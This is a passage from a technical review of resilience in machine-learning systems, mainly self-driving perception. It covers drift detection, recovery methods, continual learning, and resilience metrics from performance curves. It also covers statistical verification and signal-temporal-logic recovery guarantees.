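A third option is to switch to a simpler model when conditions change suddenly and switch back when they return to normal. The simpler model is normally less accurate, but it handles abrupt changes better and adapts to them faster.

These methods can work without changing the weights, but they need a sign of trouble, usually low confidence. A network that is confidently wrong gives no such sign, and neither does a detector that misses a bus and returns no box for it.

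### Detecting the disturbance

Recovery usually begins with an alarm from a drift detector, which monitors either a model's inputs or its errors.

Input-based monitors compare recent images with the training images, or with images from an earlier period, and raise an alarm when the two sets differ too much. They need no labels, so they can react within minutes of the first snow. But *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that they also react to harmless changes. If the city repaints its lamp posts, for example, the images change but the detector may work as well as before. When the company splits "vehicle" into finer classes, the right answers change but the images stay the same, so an input-based monitor cannot detect the change.

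Error-based monitors track how often the model is wrong. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes more than a dozen. One of the first, the Drift Detection Method, raises an alarm when the error rate rises well beyond its normal random variation. A later version, EDDM, measures the distance between consecutive errors, so it detects slow changes better than the earlier method but sudden ones less well.

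The weakness of error-based monitors is that they need correct labels, which for a bus detector come from people who look at images. Suppose they label 100 buses a day, each label arrives a week late, and the detector normally misses 20% of buses. If snow raises this to 60%, the first batch of labels makes the problem obvious, but by then the fleet has been driving in snow for a week. A rise to 25% takes longer to detect. In a batch of 100 buses, the measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a 5-point rise could easily be chance. If the alarm requires a rise of three standard deviations, it needs labels for 576 buses and comes nearly two weeks after the change.

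An operator that cannot label every image may use active learning, which sends people the images the model is least certain about to label. This is an efficient way to find buses that the detector confuses with trucks, but an image in which the detector found nothing may not count as uncertain. The missed buses, which matter most, could therefore be the last to reach a person.

Newer monitors combine several sensors, because fog or rain can blind a monitor with only one. Bagchi and colleagues also describe a 2024 design that pairs a fast monitor with a slower language model, which reasons about whether an odd scene is dangerous. They consider the language model's delay a serious obstacle for machines that must react in real time. False alarms and misses remain a problem for all such monitors.

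Flipped bits are easier to catch than backdoors. When engineers release a model, they can compute a checksum, a short number that depends on all the stored weights. The car recomputes it at intervals, and a mismatch shows that a weight has changed. A checksum cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the weights at release, because the original checksum was computed from those weights. It also misses errors that occur during a calculation and leave the weights intact. Another method runs the network on a few stored test images and compares the result with a reference value.

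The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, which the alarm alone does not reveal. A sudden fall in the score on buses could come from snow, a flipped bit or an attack. Moskalenko and colleagues judge that drift monitors are unreliable when noise, faults or attacks are also present. It therefore makes sense to check the weights first, because this is quick and rules out one explanation.

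### Restoring performance

If a checksum fails, the car can reload a stored copy of the weights. This fully corrects a flipped bit, unless the memory cell itself is broken, and removes changes an attacker made after release. It does not help with drift, because new conditions have made the stored weights obsolete too. It also does not remove a backdoor from a model that was poisoned in training, because the stored copy contains the same backdoor.

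Some systems reset without waiting for an alarm. In a method Bagchi and colleagues describe, a tamper-proof timer restarts the machine and loads trusted software from read-only memory. Engineers calculate how soon the machine could become dangerous if an attacker took control, and schedule the resets to come earlier. If a heating system would need ten minutes to reach a dangerous temperature, and restarting it and cooling it down takes three, it has to reset at least every seven minutes. This is possible because physical inertia leaves time to restart before the system becomes dangerous. A car at motorway speed has much less time, and could hardly restart its only perception system while moving.

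A fallback controller, which takes over when a monitor detects that the network may be unreliable, restores safety rather than full performance. Delseny and colleagues note that engineers generally choose machine learning for tasks that no conventional method performs as well, so the fallback can rarely do the whole job. A car can also run a second network as a check, but if the two disagree, it can't tell which is at fault and has to go to a safe state. With three networks, it can exclude the one that disagrees with the other two and keep driving. Returning to normal operation is harder, because a person or another system has to establish that the excluded network is fit to drive again. Delseny and colleagues list recovery from an abnormal mode among their open challenges.

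If the world has changed, the remaining option is to retrain. Many drift monitors first give a warning signal, which prompts the system to start saving recent data and training a replacement in the background. When the monitor then signals drift, the replacement takes over. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that this avoids constant retraining, though a false alarm leads to unnecessary training and a small local change may never set off the alarm. In a car, somebody also has to test the replacement before it takes over.

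### Adapting without forgetting

Continual learning is the attempt to keep training a model without the catastrophic forgetting that Muralidhara and colleagues measured. It involves a trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (acquiring new knowledge).

A model with a single weight w shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that the loss on clear-weather images is w², which is lowest at w = 0, and that the loss on snow images is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. After training on clear weather, w is 0. The developer now trains on snow but adds a penalty for moving away from the old value, and so minimises

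(w − 1)² + λw².

The solution is w = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, the model learns snow perfectly, but its clear-weather loss rises from 0 to 1. With λ = 9, the clear-weather loss is 0.01, but the snow loss is 0.81. With λ = 1, both losses are 0.25.

A real network has millions of weights, so it can often find values that suit both conditions. Muralidhara and colleagues got good scores in all weathers by training on old and new images together. The trade-off therefore comes more from learning the tasks one after the other without the old data than from the tasks themselves. Moskalenko and colleagues describe three responses. Developers can penalise changes to the weights, as in the example, keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones, or add new parts to the network for the new material. These respectively slow learning, require storage and enlarge the network. Repeated updates can also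 degrade a model in ways that a single update does not reveal.

Domain adaptation avoids the wait for labels. The developer has labelled images of clear streets and unlabelled images of snowy ones, and trains the network to minimise the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus a measure of how much its internal representations of the two sets differ. In one version, the developer also trains a second network to detect snow from these representations, and trains the first until the second can no longer do so. If the representations match, what the network learned about buses in clear weather should carry over to snow. But if buses are far more common in the snowy images, forcing the representations to match may move some buses into the region that the network classifies as trucks.

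Meta-learning prepares a model to adapt before anyone knows what it will have to adapt to. Developers look for starting weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over tasks τ of L_τ(U_k(θ, τ)),

where U_k(θ, τ) stands for the weights after k training steps on task τ, and L_τ is the loss on that task. Ordinary training looks for weights that perform well now, while meta-learning looks for weights that perform well after a few more steps. It takes a great deal of data and computing.

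In *Resilience-aware MLOps for resource-constrained AI-system*, Moskalenko, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to disturbances. They froze an image classifier and attached adapters, small trainable modules that correct the output of each frozen block. Each round of meta-learning picked one type of disturbance: flipped bits in the weights, altered images or a new set of classes. The adapters then trained for 40 steps of four images each, and the procedure adjusted their starting point to raise the average accuracy over those steps. Because the average includes the early steps, it rewards fast recovery as well as a good final result. The group's combined score for coping with a change of task rose by 10.5%.

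The same system can adapt to a single image that the network has trouble classifying. It makes several altered copies, averages the network's predicted probabilities p over them, and tunes the adapters to reduce the entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is high when the probability is spread across classes (0.69 for an even split between bus and truck) and low when it is concentrated on one (0.20 for a split of 95 to 5). If the entropy is still high after tuning, the system hands the decision over. This stage raised robustness to faults by 6.9% and to attacks by 4.7%. However, the procedure uses no labels, so it makes the network more confident in an answer whether or not the answer is right.

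Adversarial training, penalties on large weights, continual learning, domain adaptation and most meta-learning change a network's own weights. Thresholds, voting, monitors and fallback controllers change only the system around the network, and a reset restores its old weights. Adapters leave the original weights unchanged and train a small added part instead. Bagchi and colleagues compare adapters to software patches, and an operator can remove a bad patch to return to the network it tested. Large pre-trained models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights.

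### Methods that work against each other

Some of these methods interfere with each other, so combining them all may not give a developer every capacity. In the best-known case, Duddu and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training lowered fault tolerance. They called a network fault-tolerant if faults changed its outputs only slightly. To compare networks, however, they used a substitute measure, the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on new ones, reasoning that networks with a small gap tend to have even weights. Adversarial training widened the gap, but this is rather indirect evidence of lower fault tolerance, since a network can overfit for reasons that have little to do with how it would respond to a broken weight.

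Dangarikar and Merkel ran a more direct test in 2026, setting an increasing share of the weights to zero in steps of 10%. The adversarially trained networks began to fail at lower fault rates than the ordinary ones, and the difference became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were zero. So the conflict persists in recent work, though this test covered only a small digit-recognition network and one type of fault. The adversarially trained networks also had 15 passes through the training data, compared with 10 for the others, which may explain part of the difference, and results at moderate fault rates varied widely from run to run.

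The 2024 adapter experiment suggests that developers can avoid the conflict. Its meta-learning stage alternated between faults and attacks, and robustness rose by 5% against faults and 7% against attacks. Moskalenko and colleagues kept the two apart within each round because an attack designed for a network with corrupted weights may not work on the intact one. Perhaps the harm arises when developers train against only one type of disturbance. That would reconcile the two results, but nobody has shown it, and the experiments used different networks and faults.

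The evidence on domain adaptation is older. The 2023 review cites a 2021 study in which adapting models without labels made them easier to fool with altered inputs. Because that study predates current adaptation methods, it is better treated as a reason to test today's models for the problem than as a finding about them.

The hardest conflict arises when poisoned data imitates drift, a problem Korycki and Krawczyk described in 2020. The monitor raises an alarm, the system collects recent data, and retraining builds the attacker's examples into the weights. Every mechanism works as designed, so a faster pipeline only incorporates those examples sooner. Korycki and Krawczyk also warned that false examples can slow a model's adaptation to a real change.

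A 2023 review by Moskalenko and colleagues said that existing monitors could not tell real drift from fake. This repeats almost word for word what Korycki and Krawczyk said of the monitors available in 2020, before they built one to make that distinction. Their monitor learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, treats a rise in reconstruction error as a sign of drift, and limits the influence of corrupted examples on its own training. It withstood poisoning well in their experiments, so the review's claim is too strong, but it may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

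Filtering training data to remove poisoned examples can also prevent a model from adapting to new conditions. One defence described in the 2023 review removes any training example that lowers the model's performance. If the operator measures performance on old clear-weather images, this defence may remove the first genuine images of snow along with the poisoned ones.

Recent work has narrowed the problem without solving it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) offers guarantees for models that update after every new example, even if the attacker watches the model and adjusts. The guarantees assume that the attacker supplies only a limited share of the examples and must choose them from a restricted set, such as values that an outlier filter would let through. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied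 malware classifiers that retrain on examples selected by a drift monitor, and found that the design of some monitors weakened the attack. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still listed the poisoning of incrementally updated models under future research.

*Online AutoML* (2026) does not show that a monitor can recognise poison designed to look like drift. The study poisoned a stream of data from networked devices and checked whether the alarms of an EDDM monitor coincided with poisoned examples. None did when labels were flipped, and a few did when noise was added, such as one alarm out of 24 in one setting. Poisoned examples may still have caused other alarms, because an error-based monitor responds to a run of errors and its alarm can easily fall on a clean example just after the poisoned ones. If the monitor did overlook the poison, the model was learning from bad data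 without any warning.

### Which combinations have methods

A review of methods can show that a mechanism exists for a given capacity and disturbance, but not that the mechanisms work together in one system. Moskalenko and colleagues found virtually no studies that combined two or more types of disturbance, and concluded only that full resilience was "potentially possible". Their 2024 experiment went further by combining several stages on one classifier, each of which added a few per cent. But each test applied only one type of disturbance, to small images in ten classes.

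In the table below, "few" marks combinations for which the 2023 review and the later studies describe only one or two methods, or methods that work only in narrow conditions. Most of these combinations concern what happens after an attack or fault gets through.

| Capacity | Drift | Faults | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Varied or synthetic training images, ensembles | Even weights, capped values, duplicate parts, voting | Adversarial training, filtering of training data |
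| Graceful degradation | Coarser classes, withheld answers, simpler model | Few: withheld answers after a failed check | Few: withheld answers when an input looks altered |
| Detection | Input-based and error-based monitors | Checksums, stored test images | Few reliable ones, especially for poison that imitates drift |
| Recovery | Retraining, fallback controller | Reloaded weights, resets, fallback controller | Resets after tampering; few for poisoned training data |
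| Adaptation | Continual learning, domain adaptation, meta-learning | Few: adapters trained on injected faults | Few: adapters trained on attacks, learning rules that limit the effect of poison |

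## Measuring resilience from a performance curve

To compare adversarial training with a team that retrains the system quickly, evaluators need numbers for absorption, recovery and adaptation. They usually plot performance before, during and after a disturbance and calculate the numbers from that curve. Earthquake engineers introduced such curves in 2003. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviewed 273 publications on power grids, water supplies, hospitals and other infrastructure, and found no consensus on which number to use.

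For a machine-learning model, Moskalenko and colleagues let the horizontal axis show the amount of data processed instead of hours. The unit can be a mini-batch, a small group of examples that the model processes together. This makes experiments on different computers comparable, but it leaves out time spent waiting. If a batch holds 50 images and people can label 100 images a day, a recovery over 20 batches takes at least ten days, plus the time to test and install the new version.

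### The basic measures

Suppose two image classifiers each have an accuracy of 0.90 until the same disturbance affects both at batch 20. Model A drops to 0.80 and stays there. Model B drops to 0.50 and rises steadily back to 0.90 over the next 20 batches.

The depth of loss is the largest fall in performance, which is 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B. Response time is the delay before the system begins to counter the disturbance, which is zero for B because it starts recovering at once. Recovery time is how long the system takes to return to an acceptable level. If that level is 0.90, B takes 20 batches and A never reaches it. The average recovery rate is the depth of loss divided by the recovery time, which for B is 0.40/20 = 0.02 per batch.

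Total loss is the area between the actual curve and the one the model would have followed without the disturbance. By batch 100, A has lost 0.10 in each of 80 batches, or 8 in total. B's loss is a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.40 × 20 = 4. With 50 images in a batch, the disturbance has caused 400 extra errors in A and 200 in B.

The resilience index expresses the same area as a fraction:

R = Σ C(t) / Σ C_nominal(t),

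where C(t) is performance at time t, C_nominal(t) is what it would have been without the disturbance, and both sums run over a control period that the evaluator chooses. Over 100 batches, the nominal sum is 90, so the index is 82/90 ≈ 0.911 for A and 86/90 ≈ 0.956 for B. When there are several disturbances, Moskalenko and colleagues average the index over them.

Ganin, Massaro and colleagues (2016) had used the same formula for networks in *Operational resilience*. In one of their simulations, an attack disabled ten top-level nodes in a 1,000-node supply network. Performance fell as low as 0.4 of normal, but the index was 0.728 because it averages performance over the whole period.

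Very different curves can have the same index. If B had stayed at 0.50 for ten batches before climbing, its total loss would have doubled to 8 and its index would have been 0.911, the same as A's. B would have made many errors for a while and then returned to normal, whereas A would have become slightly worse permanently.

### The control period and the floor

Over 40 batches instead of 100, the ranking of A and B reverses. The nominal sum is 36, and the index is 34/36 ≈ 0.944 for A and 32/36 ≈ 0.889 for B. The two indices are equal at 60 batches. As the period grows, A's index approaches 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.889 and B's approaches 1, as it would for any system that fully recovers. A developer could therefore make B look almost perfectly resilient by measuring for long enough.

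Poulin and Kane found several ways of choosing the period. Some researchers use the average or longest recovery time, and others use a practical limit, such as how long a region's reserves of fresh water would last. A few cover a whole lifecycle, with periods of up to 100 years. Moskalenko and colleagues base the period on the average interval between disturbances, with good reason. Suppose the same disturbance returns every 40 batches and model A neither recovers nor falls further. After the first cycle, both models have an index of 0.889. B does better if disturbances are further apart, and A if they are closer together.

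Ending the period when the system recovers may seem natural, but it can remove recovery time from the result. *Maximum flow-based resilience analysis* gives a formula by Zobel for a system that recovers at a constant rate:

R = 1 − XT / (2T*),

where X is the fraction of performance lost at the start, T is the recovery time, and T* is the length of a fixed period that begins with the disturbance. If the period ends at recovery instead, T* equals T and the formula reduces to 1 − X/2. B would then score 0.778 whether it recovered in 20 batches or 2,000.

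Evaluators can add a floor, a level below which performance is unacceptable, however briefly it stays there. B falls below a floor of 0.70 for 10 batches, and A never does. Poulin and Kane describe measures that set the whole score to zero after a breach, and others that count only the area below the floor. Evaluators can also set a deadline for recovery. If it is 30 batches, B recovers in time and A does not. For a car's detector, B's breach is probably more urgent than A's late recovery, because a collision can happen within a single batch.

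### Adaptation between events

These measures can show adaptation. Suppose the disturbance strikes B again under the same conditions, but B falls only to 0.70 and recovers in 10 batches. Its total loss is then 1, and its index over 100 batches is 89/90 ≈ 0.989.

| Measure | Model A | Model B, first event | Model B, second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Recovery time (batches) | Never recovers | 20 | 10 |
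| Recovery rate (per batch) | None | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total loss by batch 100 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Index over 100 batches | 0.911 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
| Index over 40 batches | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.972 |
| Batches below 0.70 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

B improved on every measure except its recovery rate, which stayed at 0.02 because depth and recovery time both halved. An evaluator who looked only at the rate would conclude that B had not adapted. An index could also improve only because the second disturbance was milder. An evaluator can check this by running the old version of B through the second event. If the old version still falls to 0.50, the improvement comes from the model.

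A system can also end an event at a higher level than it started. In *Predicting Resilience with Neural Networks*, da Mata, Silva and Fiondella (2023) expect this of adaptive systems such as economies and computer systems, while a power plant with damaged equipment may at best return to normal. A higher final level complicates the index because later gains offset earlier losses. If B settled at 0.95 from batch 40, it would gain 60 × 0.05 = 3 by batch 100. Its index for the first event would then be 0.989, even though its accuracy had fallen to 0.50.

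### What to measure and what to compare it with

The choice of performance measure can change the result as much as the choice of period. In the snow tests by Mahin and colleagues, scores for buses fell much further than overall scores, so the same detectors would look much more resilient on an index based on the overall score than on one based on the bus score.

*What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019) describes a similar problem at the Oroville dam in California, which nearly collapsed in 2017. The results depended on the timescale and on whether the curve showed water storage or water release. The curves also failed to represent the adaptive actions that saved the dam, and the paper concludes that such a curve is an inappropriate model for resilience. That conclusion seems too strong for a classifier with a clear task and a fixed test set, but the objection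 is more serious for a fleet of cars, where much of the recovery depends on what engineers and operators decide to do.

Because the index compares a system with its own normal performance, a poor system can score well. A classifier that is right 60% of the time under all conditions has an index of 1. Poulin and Kane cite a comparison of traffic in American cities in which Los Angeles had longer normal delays than Jacksonville but coped better with disruption. Setting an absolute floor helps, since the 60% classifier would always be below a floor of 70%.

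The baseline can also change. Three years after Hurricane Katrina, some regions had only half as many electricity customers as before the storm. If analysts leave the missing customers out of the baseline, service looks fully restored. Similarly, a detector could look fully recovered if its operator stopped scoring the classes that the retrained version no longer recognises.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as recovery. To test adaptation to drift, Moskalenko and colleagues swap the labels of some classes and let the model continue training. They count the adaptation as successful if performance returns to at least 95% of its earlier level. In the example, that threshold is 0.855, which B reaches after about 18 batches and A never reaches. With an 85% criterion, the threshold would be 0.765, and A would never have fallen below it. Relative criteria are especially lenient for very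 accurate systems. If a system normally makes one error in 1,000 decisions, it would meet a 95% accuracy criterion even with about 51 errors in 1,000.

An average over several disturbances depends on how each is weighted. Ganin and colleagues argue that resilience should not depend on how likely an event is, so they give every event in a class equal weight, whereas traditional risk analysis weights events by probability. Suppose a fleet has an index of 0.99 in ordinary snow and 0.60 in a blizzard, and one snowfall in twenty is a blizzard. The equal-weight average is 0.795 and the probability-weighted average is 0.971. The probability-weighted average is more useful for predicting next winter's errors, but neither average shows how poorly the fleet performs in a blizzard, so evaluators should report the two conditions separately.

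Averaging the curves themselves is even riskier. If the disturbance hits B at batch 20 in one run and at batch 60 in another, the average curve dips to 0.70 twice but never goes below it, even though each run spent 10 batches below 0.70. The average curve gives the correct average index but doesn't show either breach.

### Scoring the phases separately

Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, criticize the use of the area because total loss is "dominated by whichever stage is longest or deepest". All of A's loss comes from its long period at 0.80, and B's comes from a short but deep dip. A developer would need to fix different things in each case, but can't tell from the area alone which one happened.

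One approach is to score the phases separately. Strzoda and colleagues describe measures from power grid research that cover the rate of decline, its depth, the time spent degraded and the rate of recovery. To use them, an analyst must decide where each phase begins and ends, and two analysts may choose different boundaries.

Strzoda and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to find the boundaries automatically, using 457 simulated runs of wireless networks in which some base stations or access points failed. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications. On new runs from the same simulations, the best classifier scored 98% or more for the normal and absorption phases. It scored only 74% for recovery, mostly because it mistook recovery for absorption.

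They also tried the classifiers, without further training, on 270 simulations of an airport in severe weather. Performance declined gradually in these simulations, and the classifiers detected the start of the decline too late. The best classifier's index was off by almost 10% on average, compared with less than 2% for total loss in the best case. The missed steps came early, when performance was still high, so omitting them removed little of the loss but a good deal of the remaining performance. Total loss therefore seems the safer measure when the start of a disturbance is unclear, as it often is with drift.

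The method cannot measure adaptation. Performance in every network simulation returned to its earlier level, so Strzoda and colleagues merged the adaptation phase with the normal phase that precedes the event. Automatic labels would still help an evaluator compare two events, but evidence of adaptation would have to come from that comparison.

*From Metric to Mechanism* (2026), a study of wireless networks, calculates separate scores for absorption, adaptation and recovery and combines them:

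r = λ₁ r_abs + λ₂ r_ada + λ₃ r_rec,

where the weights λ are not negative and add up to 1. "Adaptation" here means the phase between absorption and the end of recovery, so a high score does not imply a lasting change. The separate scores are informative, but the sum brings back the original problem. With equal weights, a system that scores 1, 1 and 0 gets 0.67. Multiplying the scores would give 0, and Poulin and Kane note that whether one failure should cancel everything else depends on what the people who rely on the system want.

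### From one event to a general claim

Even a perfectly measured curve describes only one event. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024), in *Do we practice what we preach?*, found that most researchers who use performance curves define resilience as a capacity but measure how a system handled a particular disruption. If a dike holds during a flood, for example, the curve gives no information about the pumps behind it. Halekotte and colleagues recommend several curves from different disturbances.

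They also point out that resilience can fall while performance stays the same. If a storm destroys a spare power line, customers notice nothing, but the next storm may cut them off. A self-driving car that loses a backup sensor has the same problem. This matters for the proposal to require resilience from design to retirement, because performance curves cannot show such a loss until another disturbance occurs. Between disturbances, an operator can check the spare sensors, the archive of old training images and the workload of the retraining crew. Halekotte and colleagues accept that such checks give only an estimate, since nobody knows exactly how much each item contributes to resilience.

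Moskalenko and colleagues propose statistical verification for disturbances that testers can generate. The testers choose a threshold th for the index, and p is the probability that a random disturbance leaves the index at or below th. They also choose the largest acceptable value of p, θ, along with a tolerance η and an error rate δ. The system should pass if p ≤ θ and fail if p > θ + η, and in either case the probability of a wrong result should be at most δ. If p lies between the two limits, either result is acceptable.

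The testers draw N disturbances independently, record a curve for each and calculate the proportion p̂ whose index is at or below th. The system passes if p̂ ≤ θ + η/2. The required number of tests comes from Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, who developed the method to test how often altered inputs change a network's answer. They use a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from the true value. The probability that p̂ is too high by η/2 or more is at most exp(−Nη²/12), and the bound for an estimate that is too low is smaller. Setting this equal to δ gives

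N = 12 ln(1/δ) / η².

If η and δ are both 0.05, the testers need about 14,400 curves. At 100 batches per curve, that is 1.4 million batches, and a model that recovers by retraining would have to retrain 14,400 times. The formula is conservative, since Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives the same assurance with a sixth as many curves.

Baluta and colleagues reduce the number further by trying easier questions first. Distinguishing p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂ takes

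N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² ln(1/δ) / (θ₂ − θ₁)²

tests, which is a small number when θ₁ and θ₂ are far apart. The method starts with wide intervals on either side of the limit and halves them until one gives a clear answer. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the basic formula requires more than 55 million tests. If the true probability is 0.3, the faster method needs only 4,246 to reject the system. The saving disappears when the true probability is very close to the limit.

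Ruling out rare but serious failures takes many tests. Moskalenko and colleagues suggest summarising test results with the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results. But if only 1–3% of random bit flips corrupt the output, as in the experiments on detectors and classifiers, these measures show no loss, and the system also passes a test with θ = 0.05. Detecting the problem requires a θ below 0.01 and a similarly small η, which can require millions of tests.

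The guarantee also covers only disturbances drawn at random from the distribution the testers chose. Random sampling can easily miss the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for. A formal proof would cover every disturbance in a stated set. Testers can generate random bit flips, but nobody has a reliable distribution of future drift to draw from.

The method of Baluta and colleagues assumes that nothing a network computes in one trial affects the next. Models that keep learning violate this assumption unless testers restore the original weights before each disturbance. Doing so lets testers measure absorption and recovery from a single event, but it erases any adaptation. To verify adaptation, they would have to treat a whole sequence of disturbances as one trial, which would make each trial even longer. Moskalenko and colleagues reported in 2023 that nearly all published verification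 concerned robustness and that nobody was yet verifying the speed of recovery.

### Trading normal performance for resilience

Resilience can come at the cost of normal performance, so developers have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Moskalenko and colleagues describe this as choosing the settings g that solve

max over g of [w J(g) + (1 − w) R(g)],

where J is performance under normal conditions, R is the resilience index and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on normal performance. Suppose that one version of a classifier has J = 0.94 and R = 0.90, and another has J = 0.90 and R = 0.96. The first gains 0.04 in normal performance and loses 0.06 in resilience, so it is the better choice only if w is greater than 0.6. A longer control period could change R for both versions and reverse the decision without any change in w.

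Developers can search for good settings by testing each candidate against the full set of disturbances, but this takes a lot of computation. Training the weights to maximise the index directly is harder, because accuracy changes in jumps as individual answers switch between right and wrong, which leaves the training algorithm without a useful gradient. Developers usually train on a smoother substitute, but improving it does not always improve the index.

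In the weighted sum, a high J can also offset a dangerous dip. If B had a slightly higher normal accuracy than every alternative, a large enough w would give it the highest sum despite its 10 batches below 0.70. Developers can prevent this by first rejecting any settings that breach the floor in testing, then maximising the sum over the rest.

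## Mathematical guarantees of recovery

A mathematical proof that a system recovers requires no test recoveries, whereas statistical verification can require thousands. But engineers need to define recovery exactly before they can prove it.

### Recovery as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements, such as "the detector finds at least 70 of every 100 buses", compare a measurement with a number. Temporal operators specify when a requirement φ must hold. G_[0,5] φ means that φ holds at every step from now until five steps from now, and F_[0,5] φ means that it holds at one or more of those steps. φ₁ U_[0,5] φ₂ means that φ₂ becomes true within five steps and φ₁ holds until then. A computer can check any such formula against a record of measurements.

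Engineers often write safety requirements with G, as in "always stay in the lane". Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider this too strict for a self-driving car, because a vehicle crowding it from the side may briefly force it over the line. They allow a violation if the car returns quickly and then stays in its lane. With a recovery deadline α and a minimum duration β, their formula is

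R_α,β(φ) = ¬φ U_[0,α] G_[0,β) φ,

where ¬ means "not". It is true if φ holds again within time α and then stays true for at least β.

Let t_rec be the time until φ first holds, and t_dur the time for which it then keeps holding. Chen and colleagues score a signal with the pair

(α − t_rec, t_dur − β).

The first number is the time to spare on recovery and the second is the time to spare on durability. A negative number means the system missed the corresponding limit.

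Suppose a fleet's detector should find at least 70 of every 100 buses, and snow begins on day 0.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses found per 100 | 50 | 60 | 66 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| Requirement holds | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Measured from day 0, t_rec is 3 days and t_dur is 4 days. If the operator sets α to 5 days and β to 2 days, the pair is (2, 2) and the fleet passes. If β is 5 days instead, the pair is (2, −1) and the fleet fails because its recovery did not last long enough.

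STL already had two robustness scores, but neither measures both properties. Space robustness is the distance between the measurement and the limit, which is −20 on day 0 and +10 on day 6. It doesn't measure how long either condition lasts. Time robustness is how much longer the present condition will last, with a minus sign if the requirement is failing. It can give the length of a failure or of a success, but it can't describe a failure followed by a success. It is also 0 on both day 2 and day 6, because each is the last day of its run, even though the detector was failing on day 2 and passing on day 6. In the new definition, t_rec is 1 on day 2 and 0 on day 6.

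Chen and colleagues also rejected a simpler formula, F_[0,α] G_[0,β) φ, which is true if any lasting recovery begins before the deadline. They rejected it because the two scores have to describe one definite recovery. Suppose the detector passes on day 3, fails on day 4 and passes from day 5 onwards. With α = 5 days and β = 2 days, the simpler formula is true, but R is false because the first recovery lasted only one day. R is therefore harsh on a noisy measurement such as a daily bus count, because one lucky day counts as the first recovery. An operator could avoid this by applying the requirement to an average over several days.

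### Comparing recoveries

Some pairs have no natural order. A system that scores (3, 3) recovers sooner than one that scores (2, 5), but its recovery does not last as long. Chen and colleagues keep both pairs instead of combining each into one number, which would require deciding how much durability to give up for faster recovery. They do rank (1, 1) above (−2, 3), because the first system meets both limits and the second recovers two steps too late.

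They extend the definition to repeated violations with the formula G R_α,β(φ), which they describe as applying the requirement to every recovery in a period, but taken literally the formula is much stricter. On day 6 in the example, φ holds but will fail the next day, so t_rec is 0, t_dur is 1 and the pair is (5, −1). The same happens just before any new violation, so whenever β is longer than one step, the formula rules out the repeated brief violations that the definition was meant to allow. Engineers can fix this by requiring R only at times when φ is false.

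A system can also get a failing score because the recording ends. In one of the group's simulations, a delivery drone flew for 130 seconds without exceeding its height limit of 120 metres. With both limits set at four seconds, its worst pair was still (4, −4), because the last instant of the recording left no time to show durability.

Chen and colleagues prove that their scores are consistent with the logic, so two positive scores guarantee that the formula is true of the recorded signal, but not that the drone will recover on its next flight. The definition is useful for learning-enabled systems because it refers only to measurements, so engineers can apply it to a neural network without knowing how the network works. Bennis and colleagues adopt it for wireless networks.

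### Proving which recoveries are possible

To prove something about future behaviour, engineers need a model of how the system responds to its controls. Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a linear model,

x_{t+1} = F x_t + G u_t,

where x is the system's state, u is the control action, and F and G are fixed matrices. Their controller, ResilienC, looks for the plan with the longest durability, then repeats the search while demanding a faster recovery each time, until no plan is fast enough. A selection rule picks one of the best plans, the controller carries out its first action, and the search starts again from the new state.

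In a lane-keeping test, a simulated car started outside its lane. It had 1.8 seconds to recover and then had to meet the lane requirement for at least 2.5 seconds. The search covered the next six seconds and found three best plans:

| Plan | Time to recover (s) | Time then in compliance (s) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 | 4.0 | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| Intermediate | 1.7 | 0.3 | (0.1, −2.2) |
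| Aggressive | 1.6 | 0.2 | (0.2, −2.3) |

The aggressive plan returns the car to the lane first, but the car overshoots and leaves again almost immediately. None of the plans meets both limits. Because the search provably finds all the best trade-offs, no sequence of steering actions could have met them from that starting point in that model, a result that random tests could only have suggested.

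The proof depends on the linear model, which assumes a constant forward speed and no further disturbance during the recovery. The controller also needs a lot of computation. Each decision took 78 milliseconds on average in the lane-keeping test, where a step lasts 100 milliseconds, but 11.5 seconds in a test with two delivery robots. Chen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to imitate the controller, because the network would be much faster. But the proof would not cover the network, so engineers would need a separate guarantee for it.

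### How a network forgets an anomaly

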